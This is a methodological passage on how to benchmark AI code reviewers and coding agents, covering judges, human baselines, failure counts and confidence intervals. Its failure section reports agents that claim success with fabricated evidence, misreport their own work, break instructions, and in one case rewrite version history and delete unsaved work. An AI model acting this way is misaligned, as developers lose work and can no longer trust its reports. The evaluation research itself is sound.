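Bugs made by simple swaps, such as changing a single operator, tend to be too easy to catch. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compared them with bugs from code written by language models, using the same 42 hardware designs and twelve models as reviewers. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 bugs from the model-written code, but only 9 of 504 single-operator changes. Their main weakness, which a test with only faulty designs would not have revealed, was that they rejected the correct version of the design more than a fifth of the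 time in both cases.

When a model writes the bugs, somebody also has to confirm that they are bugs. In the same study, most reviewers seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one specially trained generator. An audit then found errors in the simulations used to determine which designs were faulty.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much larger gap between injected and real bugs. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the five models tested, had an F1 of 0.847 on 100 injected bugs and 0.066 on 50 real pull requests. Most of that gap probably comes from other differences between the two sets. The median change was 5 lines long for the injected bugs and 117 for the real ones, and scores fell steeply on longer changes. The faults in the real pull requests were also labelled automatically, based on the places a bug fix had changed, even though the fixes included formatting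 and tidying. Raj works at VibeOps, which makes a review tool. The study is a good reason to report results for injected and real bugs separately, but it gives a poor estimate of how much they differ.

Injected bugs are most useful as a quick check. A reviewer that can't find a reversed comparison in a five-line change isn't worth testing further. One that finds it still needs to be tested on real pull requests.

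### Tests of whether a comment leads to the right fix

A review comment may identify the right problem but recommend the wrong solution. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, March 2026) describes c-CRAB, which tries to catch this with executable tests. For each human review comment, GPT-5.2 wrote a test that failed on the code as submitted and passed after the author had addressed the comment. The tool being evaluated reviews the original code, a coding agent revises the code using the tool's comments, and the test runs on the result. Zhang and colleagues kept only cases where the agent passed the test when given the human comment, so a failure is more likely to come from the tool's review than from the agent. This left 234 tests from 184 pull requests.

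| Tool | Comments per pull request | All tests passed | Tests that run the code passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% | 38.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% | 38.1% |

The often-quoted result that tools solve about 40% of c-CRAB combines all four tools, which together passed 97 of the 234 tests. No single tool passed a third of the tests. Human reviewers score 100% only because of how the benchmark selects its tests, so that figure doesn't measure how well people review code.

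One example shows the method's strength and its main fault. A change added a database text field limited to 200 characters, and the human reviewer asked for a field type with no limit. Claude Code noticed that longer names might not fit, but suggested raising the limit to 400 or documenting it. The agent's revision fairly failed the test, since a 401-character name would still cause trouble. But the test looks for the name of the unlimited field type in the source code, so it could also reject a different change that solved the problem.

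Most of the tests (82%) inspect the text of the code instead of running it. These tests have the same weakness as the overly strict tests that OpenAI found in coding benchmarks. On the 42 tests that do run the code, Codex did as well as Claude Code while making about a quarter as many comments.

Despite the low pass rates, two people who read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests judged 77 of them (84%) useful. The tools mostly raised different issues from the human reviewers. They commented more on edge cases and testing, and less on design, documentation and maintainability. The test used the March 2026 versions of the products.

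### Language models as judges

Most of these benchmarks need a way to decide whether a comment matches a listed fault, and comparing the wording isn't enough. In one c-CRAB example, Codex and a human reviewer described the same crash, but their comments scored zero on a standard measure of overlapping phrases. Reading thousands of comments by hand is expensive, so benchmark builders usually use an LLM judge.

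For CR-Bench-v2, Pereira and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash score the same comments. The judges agreed on the direction of effects, such as self-criticism helping every model detect more defects, but their usefulness scores differed widely. GPT-5.4 rated 95.5% of GPT-5-mini's one-pass comments useful, compared with 74.8% for Claude and 36.6% for DeepSeek. A vendor could therefore more than double its usefulness score by changing the judge. The judges were much closer on the share of known defects those comments had found, at 25.9%, 21.3% and 23.0%, respectively.

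People disagree about usefulness too. Two engineers and a technical director each labelled 60 of GPT-5.2's comments as a hit on the known bug, another valid suggestion or noise. Agreement between any two of them ranged from 48% to 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label on 43 of the 60 comments (71.7%), so it was about as reliable as another expert, but the experts weren't very reliable by this measure. A tool's usefulness score therefore depends partly on which person or model labels its comments.

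Judges agree more when the question is narrower. *SWR-Bench* (2025) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was between 0.71 and 0.87 for every pairing of people and models when they judged whether a review had found the known issue. When judges gave reviews a general quality score, the scores predicted which of two reviews people preferred with a kappa of only 0.31 to 0.45. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found a smaller difference in the same direction. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, agreement with people was 0.67 for checking whether comments covered the known defects and 0.55 for scoring the comments' quality.

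Judges' verdicts also depend on the choice of model, the task format and the wording of the prompt, as *Bias in the Loop* (2026) notes in a review of earlier studies. As a sensible precaution, SecPRBench has its judge list three to six conditions that distinguish the target flaw from similar ones nearby, and only then match comments. With this step, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 96.9% of verdicts, though two models from one company may share blind spots. CRBugBench takes a majority vote of judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On a sample of 40 reviews, the vote agreed with people with a kappa of 0.89.

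An LLM judge is therefore good enough to decide whether a comment describes a particular bug, if people check a sample of its decisions. Its ratings are weak evidence for a claim like "90% of our comments are useful", and comparing two tools scored by different judges is nearly meaningless.

### Scoring the comments at Larkfield

Larkfield's planned test has 200 pull requests with a known serious fault and 200 ordinary ones. The two halves need different scoring.

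For the faulty half, the two engineers who decided which faults were serious write a short description of what triggers each fault, what goes wrong and why. An LLM judge then decides whether any comment on each pull request explains that fault. Suppose it marks 130 of the 200 faults as explained. The engineers check 50 of those and confirm 46, or 92%. They also check 50 of the 70 marked as missed and find that the tool had explained 3, or 6%. The corrected estimate is 0.92 × 130 + 0.06 × 70, or about 124 faults. This puts the tool's recall at about 62%, compared with 65% from the judge's labels alone. Larkfield scores its senior engineers' comments the same way, since a judge may favor one style of writing over another.

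The ordinary half has no list to match the comments against, so people have to read them. Suppose the tool left 600 comments on these 200 pull requests and the senior engineers left 300. Larkfield draws 100 from each group, rewrites them in the same plain style and mixes them together. The two engineers independently label every comment as correct and worth making, correct but trivial, or wrong. At ten minutes per comment, the labeling takes the two engineers about 67 hours in total.

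The two engineers judging the comments will disagree about some of them, and Larkfield shouldn't hide that by making them settle on one answer. Suppose both call 24 of the tool's 100 comments wrong, and at least one of them calls 38 wrong. The tool averages three comments per pull request, so between 0.72 and 1.14 of them are wrong. If the corresponding counts for the senior engineers' comments are 4 and 12, the senior engineers make between 0.06 and 0.18 wrong comments per pull request. The tool therefore makes 0.66 more wrong comments per pull request than they do if Larkfield counts only those both judges call wrong, and 0.96 more if it counts those either judge calls wrong. Larkfield had set the limit at one, so in this sample the tool passes on either count, though only just on the second.

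## Human and simple baselines

Larkfield's result depends as much on how well its senior engineers did as on how well the tool did. If it had rushed them, or picked people who had never seen the code, the same tool would have looked better. A comparison with engineers needs a human baseline, meaning a measured score for people on the same tasks, and many published comparisons don't have one.

Kumar scored eight models against human review comments and concluded that AI code review "remains far below human expert performance", but he had no scores for people. His best model found 31% of the issues, and he estimated the gap at 20 to 40 percentage points by assuming that a second human reviewer would find 50% to 70%. That assumption may well be right, but reviewers disagree so much that a second reviewer could plausibly have found only 30%, in which case the best models already matched a human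 reviewer.

### How many faults people find

Professional developers who reviewed code unaided found a median of 50% of the problems planted in it, in an experiment reported by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, such as a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe, and analysed reviews by 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience.

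*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) had 146 developers review a code change that contained an ordinary bug and one of two security flaws. About half (76) found the bug. Eighty got an SQL injection flaw, a well-known type that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, and 52 of them found it. Only 14 of the other 66 found their flaw, which had the same root cause, a missing check on user input, but no well-known attack to remind them of it.

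Neither experiment found that more years of experience helped. Tufano and colleagues' estimate and standard error imply that ten extra years would move a developer's chance of spotting a problem from 50% to somewhere between 35% and 56%. The true range is probably wider, because the calculation treats each problem as a separate observation even when one person looked for several. In the 2021 experiment, years of experience made no significant difference, but developers who had reviewed code more often in the past year did better.

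By contrast, *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) describes two studies of real projects that linked reviewer experience to fewer bugs. In one, parts of a program were more likely to have defects if their reviewers lacked experience of both writing and reviewing code. These are correlations, and may partly reflect companies giving experienced reviewers different code.

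Both sets of results could still be right. Tufano and colleagues chose programs that any experienced developer could understand, so knowing a particular codebase was no advantage. According to *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015), professionals wrote no better code than students when both had to use a method that was new to them. Experience seems to help most on work similar to what a developer has done before, and toy programs are unlike the work developers do in their jobs.

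### What else reviewers contribute

Much of code review isn't about bugs. The usual reference is Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) summarises it as showing that knowledge transfer and code improvement were just as important as finding defects. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human inspection, describes the same study more harshly, saying that most comments were style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent. Even among the defects that reviewers find, 75% make the code harder to change later without breaking anything now, according to a finding cited in *Does Order Matter?* (2026).

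AI reviewers comment on a narrower range of topics than human reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Over 95% of the AI agents' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked questions to understand the change, discussed testing and shared knowledge. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT found only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers suggested, though about 40% of its other suggestions were meaningful.

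On c-CRAB, the benchmark that turns human comments into tests, Zhang and colleagues found that tools passed only 8% to 27% of the tests about maintainability. Such comments can depend on a project's conventions. In one example from the paper, a reviewer asked an author to detect Google's Colab service through the setting `COLAB_GPU` instead of `IS_COLAB`, because the rest of the project did it that way. A maintainer would know this convention, but someone who saw only the change couldn't guess it.

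A test that counts only bugs may therefore leave out the work on which senior engineers differ most from juniors.

### Separating seniors from juniors

If a company's junior engineers catch as many faults as its seniors, a tool that matches the seniors also matches the juniors, so its score isn't evidence that it performs like a senior engineer.

The tester should compare senior and junior engineers' scores before looking at the tool's. If the seniors aren't clearly better, the tester can choose other tasks, score something other than bugs, or drop the word "senior" and claim only that the tool matches the company's engineers.

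If the seniors are clearly better, the tool's score has a place on a scale:

position = (tool − juniors) / (seniors − juniors)

If juniors score 55%, seniors 70% and the tool 62%, the tool's position is 7/15, or about halfway from junior to senior. The formula is useless when the two groups' scores are close together. If the juniors had scored 69%, one extra point for the tool would move it the whole distance from junior to senior.

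Even if seniors clearly outperform juniors, their lead may come from knowing the codebase, since they have often been at the company longer. Comparing recently hired seniors with juniors who have been there for years gives a rough idea of how much familiarity matters.

A good test of seniority in people may be a poor one for tools. If seniors score higher because they have memorised more kinds of security flaw, a model could match them on that knowledge alone. A person who has that knowledge has usually also spent years seeing systems fail, but a model can learn it from text. The test should include several kinds of fault, and the tester should check whether the tool matches the seniors on each.

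### Choosing the people and their conditions

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what AI developers should report about tests of their models' chemical and biological abilities, and its rules for human baselines also suit coding tests. Under these rules, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why. A vendor that claims its coding tool performs like a senior engineer could reasonably follow the same rules.

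"Senior" should mean the grade the company gave each engineer before the test. Years of experience are a poor substitute, because some experienced developers are mediocre and some relative novices are very good. Choosing only the company's best engineers would set a higher standard than the vendor claims to meet, and choosing people after seeing their scores would be circular.

One or two engineers are too few for a baseline, because their scores may reflect individual differences more than seniority. Recruiting more is hard, especially if they aren't paid. Tufano and colleagues invited 82 developers, of whom 40 signed up and 32 completed at least one review. Those who finish may be keener than the average engineer, which would make the baseline too high.

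Careless reviewers make the human baseline too low. In the 2021 experiment, the reward was a $5 donation to charity, and the researchers planted the ordinary bug partly as a check on effort. If most people who missed the security flaw had also missed the bug, they might not have been trying. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four pieces of code. Some left no comments on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began requiring at least one comment partway through the study. A company can avoid much of this carelessness by running the test in paid working hours. It shouldn't pay a bonus for each fault found unless wrong comments reduce the bonus, because reviewers will otherwise leave too many comments.

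How well the human reviewers should know the code depends on the claim being tested. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *CodeReviewBench* that outside experts lack the code author's knowledge of a project and its priorities. A buyer that might replace some of its own engineers' reviews should test the tool against those engineers. A vendor that hires outsiders is comparing its tool with senior engineers who are new to the project, and should say so.

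The time limit can change the task. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) gave people up to ten minutes per review and cut the files to an average of 77 lines so that they could finish. Tufano and colleagues recorded more than 50 hours of reviewing across 72 longer reviews, or roughly 40 minutes each. Either length can be reasonable, but a ten-minute limit on a 600-line change would mostly measure how fast people read. The fairest limit is close to the time reviewers at the company normally take, and it allows breaks because attention drops towards the end of a long change.

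In a test of whether a tool matches a senior engineer, the engineers have to work without AI, or the test partly compares one model with another. This makes them slightly atypical, since 81% of Butler and colleagues' participants used AI for code reviews at least occasionally, and 34% did so often or always. The engineers should keep their other tools, including search and the ability to run the code, but they mustn't see the tool's review first. When Tufano and colleagues gave developers an AI review to start from, the developers mostly commented on the lines it mentioned, and found no more of the planted problems than developers who started without one.

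Finally, people and tools should get the same chance to revise. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers told the 80 people who had missed the security flaw that there was one, and asked them to look again. Twenty then found it, which raised the overall detection rate from 45% to 59%. Both a tool and a person may review their own comments before submitting them, since this involves no outside help. A hint that a fault exists is help, so it should be given to all participants or withheld from all of them.

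### Cheap baselines

Vendors usually compare their tools with rival products, but buyers also need to know how much of the same result they could get from a nearly free alternative.

An organisation may already have a static analyser, a program that looks for faults without running the code. Simple ones match patterns, while more advanced ones, such as CodeQL, trace how data moves between functions. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), most analysers have high false-positive rates. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) reports that CodeQL found 28% of the known vulnerabilities in its tests, with 63% of its alerts correct, and that SonarQube found 19%, with 57% correct. Those scores are easy to beat. In *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review* (2025), human reviewers did better than both SonarQube and the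 language models on a company's C# pull requests, although those models were much weaker than today's. It is more useful to count the faults that the new tool catches and the analyser misses. SQL injection is a standard target for analysers, so a product shouldn't get much credit for finding one, even though 28 of 80 developers didn't.

A plain prompt to the tool's underlying model is a tougher baseline. Tufano and colleagues gave ChatGPT Plus, then running GPT-4, the program and a one-sentence request for "a detailed code review". It found 42% of the planted problems on average, not far below the 50% median of professionals working unaided. A product built on GPT-4 could therefore have come close to those professionals even if its makers had added nothing to the model.

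Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, did something similar with current models. They gave Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 the same generic review prompt inside Claude Code and let them run tests. Each model reviewed 90 agent-written Django patches at each of three effort levels. All the patches passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but 55 failed stricter ones. The 270 Opus reviews cost $23.30, or about nine cents each, and the Haiku reviews cost about half a cent each. PC Gamer put the cost of a review by Anthropic's own review product at $15 to $25, though probably for larger changes.

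The cheap reviews weren't good enough to rely on, since even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. But across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected correct patches in only 27 of 315 reviews. Shen and colleagues also found that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have required what the stricter tests checked, so the prompt may be better than its score suggests. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that reviews agents' code before it is merged. A company selling such software should be able to show how far its product improves on these figures.

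For a fair comparison, the plain prompt should run on the same model as the product, with the same access to the codebase. If the vendor won't name its model, the tester can use the strongest one available when the product came out. Whoever writes the prompt shouldn't see the test cases or spend weeks tuning it, since the baseline should show what an ordinary engineer could set up in an afternoon.

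The previous version of the product is also worth testing. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues found that a retired version of Qodo, an AI code reviewer, scored 13 points lower than its successor. A vendor that said both versions reviewed like a senior engineer would need to explain which one it meant. An old version may no longer be available, so a buyer should keep the comments from every test and run each new version on the same pull requests.

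### Larkfield's comparison

Larkfield already plans to have eight senior engineers review 400 pull requests, half of them with a known serious fault. It adds eight juniors and a plain prompt:

1. Each junior reviews the same 50 pull requests as one of the seniors, and must not have seen them before either. Larkfield records how long each person has worked there.

2. The engineers do ten reviews a week for five weeks, in working hours, with up to 30 minutes for each. They can search the codebase and run the program, but can't use AI or ask colleagues. The 16 engineers need at most 400 hours in total, half of which Larkfield had already budgeted for the seniors.

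3. The tool and the plain prompt review all 400 pull requests. At Shen and colleagues' average price for Opus, the prompt costs about $35.

4. Someone outside the test removes every name and grade, then rewrites and mixes the comments as Larkfield had already planned. Nobody gets credit for a fault unless the grader can quote the words that describe it, a rule that the judges followed in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026).

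5. Larkfield compares the seniors with the juniors first, and only then looks at the scores of the tool and the prompt.

Butler and colleagues' experiment shows why the graders shouldn't know who wrote what. Engineers rated code labelled as the work of either an entry-level engineer or a principal engineer, one level above senior. They rated the same code as slightly worse, less readable and less secure when the label said entry-level. A second label, which said whether the author had used AI, had no detectable effect. Larkfield also hides AI use from the graders, because nearly all the engineers in the experiment used AI themselves, and earlier studies in other settings did find a penalty for it. The experiment tested ratings of code, not review comments, but a grader who expects seniors to be right could easily make the same mistake.

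Suppose these are the results, counting a comment as wrong if either grader calls it wrong:

| Reviewer | Faults caught, out of 200 | Wrong comments per ordinary pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Senior engineers | 140 (70%) | 0.18 |
| Junior engineers | 110 (55%) | 0.25 |
| Tool | 124 (62%) | 1.14 |
| Plain prompt | 118 (59%) | 1.90 |

The seniors lead the juniors by 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 24, so the test seems to separate the grades. The interval is somewhat too narrow because each score comes from only eight people. The tool is 8 points behind the seniors, with an interval from 17 behind to 1 ahead, and 7 points ahead of the juniors, with an interval from 3 behind to 17 ahead. The tool could therefore be at either level on fault-finding, and Larkfield can't yet accept or reject the vendor's claim.

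Comparing the tool with the prompt makes the purchase easier to judge. The tool catches only six more faults, but it makes 0.76 fewer wrong comments per pull request, or about 2,700 fewer over the 3,600 pull requests that Larkfield's engineers write in a year. At two minutes per comment, Larkfield would save about 90 hours of reading. If the vendor charges $1.50 a review and the prompt costs nine cents, the tool costs about $5,100 more a year, or roughly $56 for each hour saved, without counting the value of the extra faults it catches. The tool may therefore be worth buying even though the test hasn't shown that it reviews like a senior engineer.

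## Counting failures and stating uncertainty

Two coding agents that each complete 70% of Larkfield's tasks can cause very different amounts of trouble. On the other 30%, one might stop and report that it is stuck, while the other might hand in broken code and report that the work is done. The success rate doesn't capture this difference, so a tester also has to count each kind of failure.

### Which failures to count

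| Failure | What to record |
|---|---|
| No result | Runs that end without a usable patch or review |
| Wrong result that looks finished | Runs in which the tool reports success but the work is wrong or incomplete |
| Damage to other code | Patches that break something that used to work |
| Security flaw | Working patches that an attacker could exploit |
| Missed severe bug | Known severe faults that a code reviewer doesn't report |
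| False alarm | Wrong comments per pull request |
| Time lost to correction | Hours people spend checking, explaining and repairing |

One run can fail in several of these ways, so the counts may add up to more than the number of failed runs.

Coding agents often produce wrong results that look finished. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) classified 1,184 failed runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success and fabricated evidence for it. In 18%, it stopped soon after the run could no longer succeed. The mistake that made a run unrecoverable typically came at about step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble didn't appear until about step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2, and the command failed without an error message. GPT-5 then built an entire website in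 the wrong place and got its first error at step 23.

Newer models may fabricate less than the 2025 models in that study, but they still misreport their work. On SWE-CoWork, nearly a third of the requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 listed as done failed their tests.

Work can also look finished when part of it is missing. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) examined 1,000 requirements that agents had failed to meet when building whole programs. Of these, the agents had left out 32.4% entirely and only partly implemented another 21.7%. Such gaps are easy to miss when reading only the agent's code, so it helps to check the result against a list of requirements.

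Security flaws can be even harder to notice, because the code works. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports results on SusVibes, a benchmark with separate tests for function and security. GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness passed the functional tests on 93% of the 186 tasks but the security tests on only 28%, so at least 120 of its patches worked but failed the security tests. The share of such patches would probably be lower in ordinary work, because SusVibes takes its tasks from code changes that fixed vulnerabilities (*Last Secure Code Benchmark*, 2026). A buyer could have a security specialist read the patches that pass its ordinary tests.

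Most of the harm to developers, though, seems to be wasted time. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or complained, and found 16,118. In 38% of them the agent had broken an explicit instruction, in 27% it had misread the request, and in 23% it had misreported its own work. Only 18% involved faulty code. The rate of these moments fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. The logs leave out problems that developers fixed without comment, so faulty code may be more common than these figures suggest.

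### Severity

Tang and colleagues also classified the damage. In about 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted unsaved work. A team might prefer an agent that misreads a hundred requests to one that causes a single episode like this, but a plain count of failures would rank the second agent higher.

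A code reviewer's overall catch rate can mislead in the same way. GPT-5.2 found about a third of the known defects on CR-Bench-v2, but Pereira and colleagues report that it found 45.8% of the high-severity ones and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones. The overall rate therefore understated how well it found high-severity defects.

Larkfield could find the opposite. Its 200 known faults are all serious, but some are much worse than others:

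| Severity | Example | Known faults | Tool caught | Seniors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Loses or exposes patient records | 30 | 12 (40%) | 26 (87%) |
| Major | Double-books patients or causes an outage | 110 | 68 (62%) | 78 (71%) |
| Moderate | Forces Larkfield to undo the change | 60 | 44 (73%) | 36 (60%) |
| All | | 200 | 124 (62%) | 140 (70%) |

Overall, the tool is eight percentage points behind the senior engineers. But it missed 18 of the 30 critical faults, while they missed four, so Larkfield would be unwise to let it replace them on code that handles patient records.

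Larkfield should publish the number of faults at each severity level rather than a single weighted score, because readers who disagreed with the weights couldn't undo them. People should assign the severity levels, using written definitions, before they see what any reviewer caught. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade severity, it matched the experts' agreed label on only 64% of a sample. The two experts had initially agreed on 71%.

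### Why one run isn't enough

A coding agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. In one pair of runs, a model's first 93 tokens were identical, and the wording of its next thought differed slightly. One run then put the new code in the wrong place, while the other solved the problem.

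Repeated runs show whether an agent is inconsistent or can't do some of the tasks. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of success on every task. It will succeed at least once in five runs on 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97% of tasks, and in all five on only 0.8⁵ = 33%. A second agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the others, so both of its figures are 80%. After one run of each, the two agents would probably have similar scores.

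Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* runs pass@*k*, and the chance of success in all *k* runs pass^*k*. If an agent succeeded in *c* of *m* runs on a task, the estimates for that task are:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a* items, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The benchmark's figures are averages over all tasks.

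Real agents fall between the two extremes. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the model Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of problems on an average run, 76.2% at least once in five runs, and 49.1% in all five. If its chance of success had been 63.5% on every problem, the last two figures would have been about 99% and 10%. Most problems must therefore have been either fairly easy or nearly impossible for it. *AgentLens* (2026) found more inconsistency in GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen partly for that reason. Over five runs of 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

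A high pass@5 is useful to a buyer only if somebody can tell which of the five attempts worked. A benchmark has hidden tests to check this, but a company with a new feature request usually doesn't. Pass^5 is the better guide for jobs that run overnight with nobody checking.

### A confidence interval for a small test

Suppose an AI code reviewer finds 41 of 50 known bugs, as one vendor's did on its own benchmark. The Wilson interval is a good way to show how uncertain that 82% is. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of bugs and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs between these two values:

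[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 41 of 50, this gives 69% to 90%. The reviewer may miss one bug in ten or nearly one in three.

The more familiar formula is *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Miller (2024) recommends it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for AI evaluations with many questions, but it works badly on small tests. If the reviewer had found all 50 bugs, the formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would be 93% to 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative.

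The Wilson interval is also useful when a test records no failures. If Larkfield's agent deletes no data in 80 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 4.6%, which would mean about 165 incidents over the 3,600 changes Larkfield's engineers make in a year. A test of this size can't rule out rare disasters, so Larkfield has to prevent them by limiting what the agent can delete.

### When 80 results are worth 14

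Both formulas assume that the results are independent. Repeated runs on one task aren't, because an agent that has failed a hard task seven times will probably fail it an eighth time. If *n* tasks get *R* runs each, the number of independent results they are worth is:

*nR* / (1 + (*R* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the results of runs on the same task. It is zero if the result of one run does not help predict the others, and one if all the runs on a task always have the same result.

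Specific Labs ran each agent eight times on each of ten private tasks. If *ρ* is 0.7, each agent's 80 runs give about as much information as 14 independent results (80 / 5.9). The best agent succeeded in 31 of its 80 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives an interval of 29% to 50% for its success rate, but correcting for the correlation widens it to 18% to 64%.

A correlation of 0.7 is plausible, though correlations vary. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 short programming problems and found a median correlation of 0.744. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found values from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a benchmark of general agent tasks. Over that range, Specific Labs' 80 runs would give about as much information as 12 to 26 independent runs.

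More runs are therefore a poor substitute for more tasks. Zhou and colleagues estimate that even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Two or three runs per task are enough to estimate *ρ*, and after that the money is usually better spent on new tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend nine runs per agent to detect a two-point improvement, but they were comparing agents on 500 fixed problems. A buyer wants to know how an agent will do on other work, so the choice of tasks matters more than the number of runs.

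Tasks can also be correlated with each other. Qiu (2026) found in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* that 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two projects give about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark. Larkfield avoids most of this problem by drawing its tasks from across its codebase.

A tester who runs each task several times can average the results for each task and calculate the confidence interval from those averages. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that handles correlated results and sample sizes.

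These calculations don't account for mistakes by an LLM judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors in two applications were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that allowed for the choice of judge and prompt. Adding more tasks doesn't remove the error from that choice. Larkfield's engineers have already checked half of the judge's verdicts on the tool's reviews, so they check the rest, and make sure every verdict on the senior engineers' reviews is checked too. Suppose the totals stay at 124 and 140.

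### How many faults a test needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Testers commonly aim for 80%. If two reviewers catch shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the faults, and each reviews a different set, the number of faults needed in each set is about:

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and 95% confidence. Distinguishing a reviewer that catches 50% of faults from one that catches 65% takes about 167 faults per set, or 334 in total. A comparison on 50 pull requests would usually miss that difference.

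Giving both reviewers the same faults is more efficient, because each fault tests both of them and neither can get an easier set by luck. The number needed then depends on how often exactly one of them catches a fault:

7.85 × share of faults on which they differ / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the two reviewers differ on 35% of the faults, about 120 faults are enough. Most of the reduction from 334 comes from testing both reviewers on the same faults. If their successes were unrelated, they would differ on 50% of the faults, and the test would still need only about 174. The further reduction to 120 comes from both reviewers tending to find the same faults easy or hard.

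Detecting smaller differences takes a much larger test. In Miller's example, a test needs about 970 questions to detect a three-point difference between two models, even though both models answer every question.

### No significant difference doesn't mean equal

Suppose a vendor gives its tool 20 faults and a group of senior engineers another 20. The engineers catch 14 and the tool catches 10. The 95% interval for the difference runs from the tool being about 50 percentage points behind to 10 ahead. Because the interval includes zero, the vendor can truthfully report "no statistically significant difference" from senior engineers. But the tool might still catch less than half as many faults as they do. The smaller the test, the easier it is to get this result, so it can't be evidence of equality.

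Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a cheaper or safer drug against an established one, and they solve it with a non-inferiority margin. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* defines this as the loss of effectiveness that is acceptable given the new treatment's other benefits. Researchers have to justify the margin and set it while planning the trial. They can call the new treatment non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval is better than the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the same procedure for computer science.

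A non-inferiority test allows the tool to be better than the engineers. An equivalence test is stricter because the interval has to stay within the margin on both sides.

AI companies and researchers often claim equal performance without stating a margin in advance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original and found that none stated a numerical margin in advance. The audit didn't cover coding tools, but "performs like a senior engineer" is the same kind of claim.

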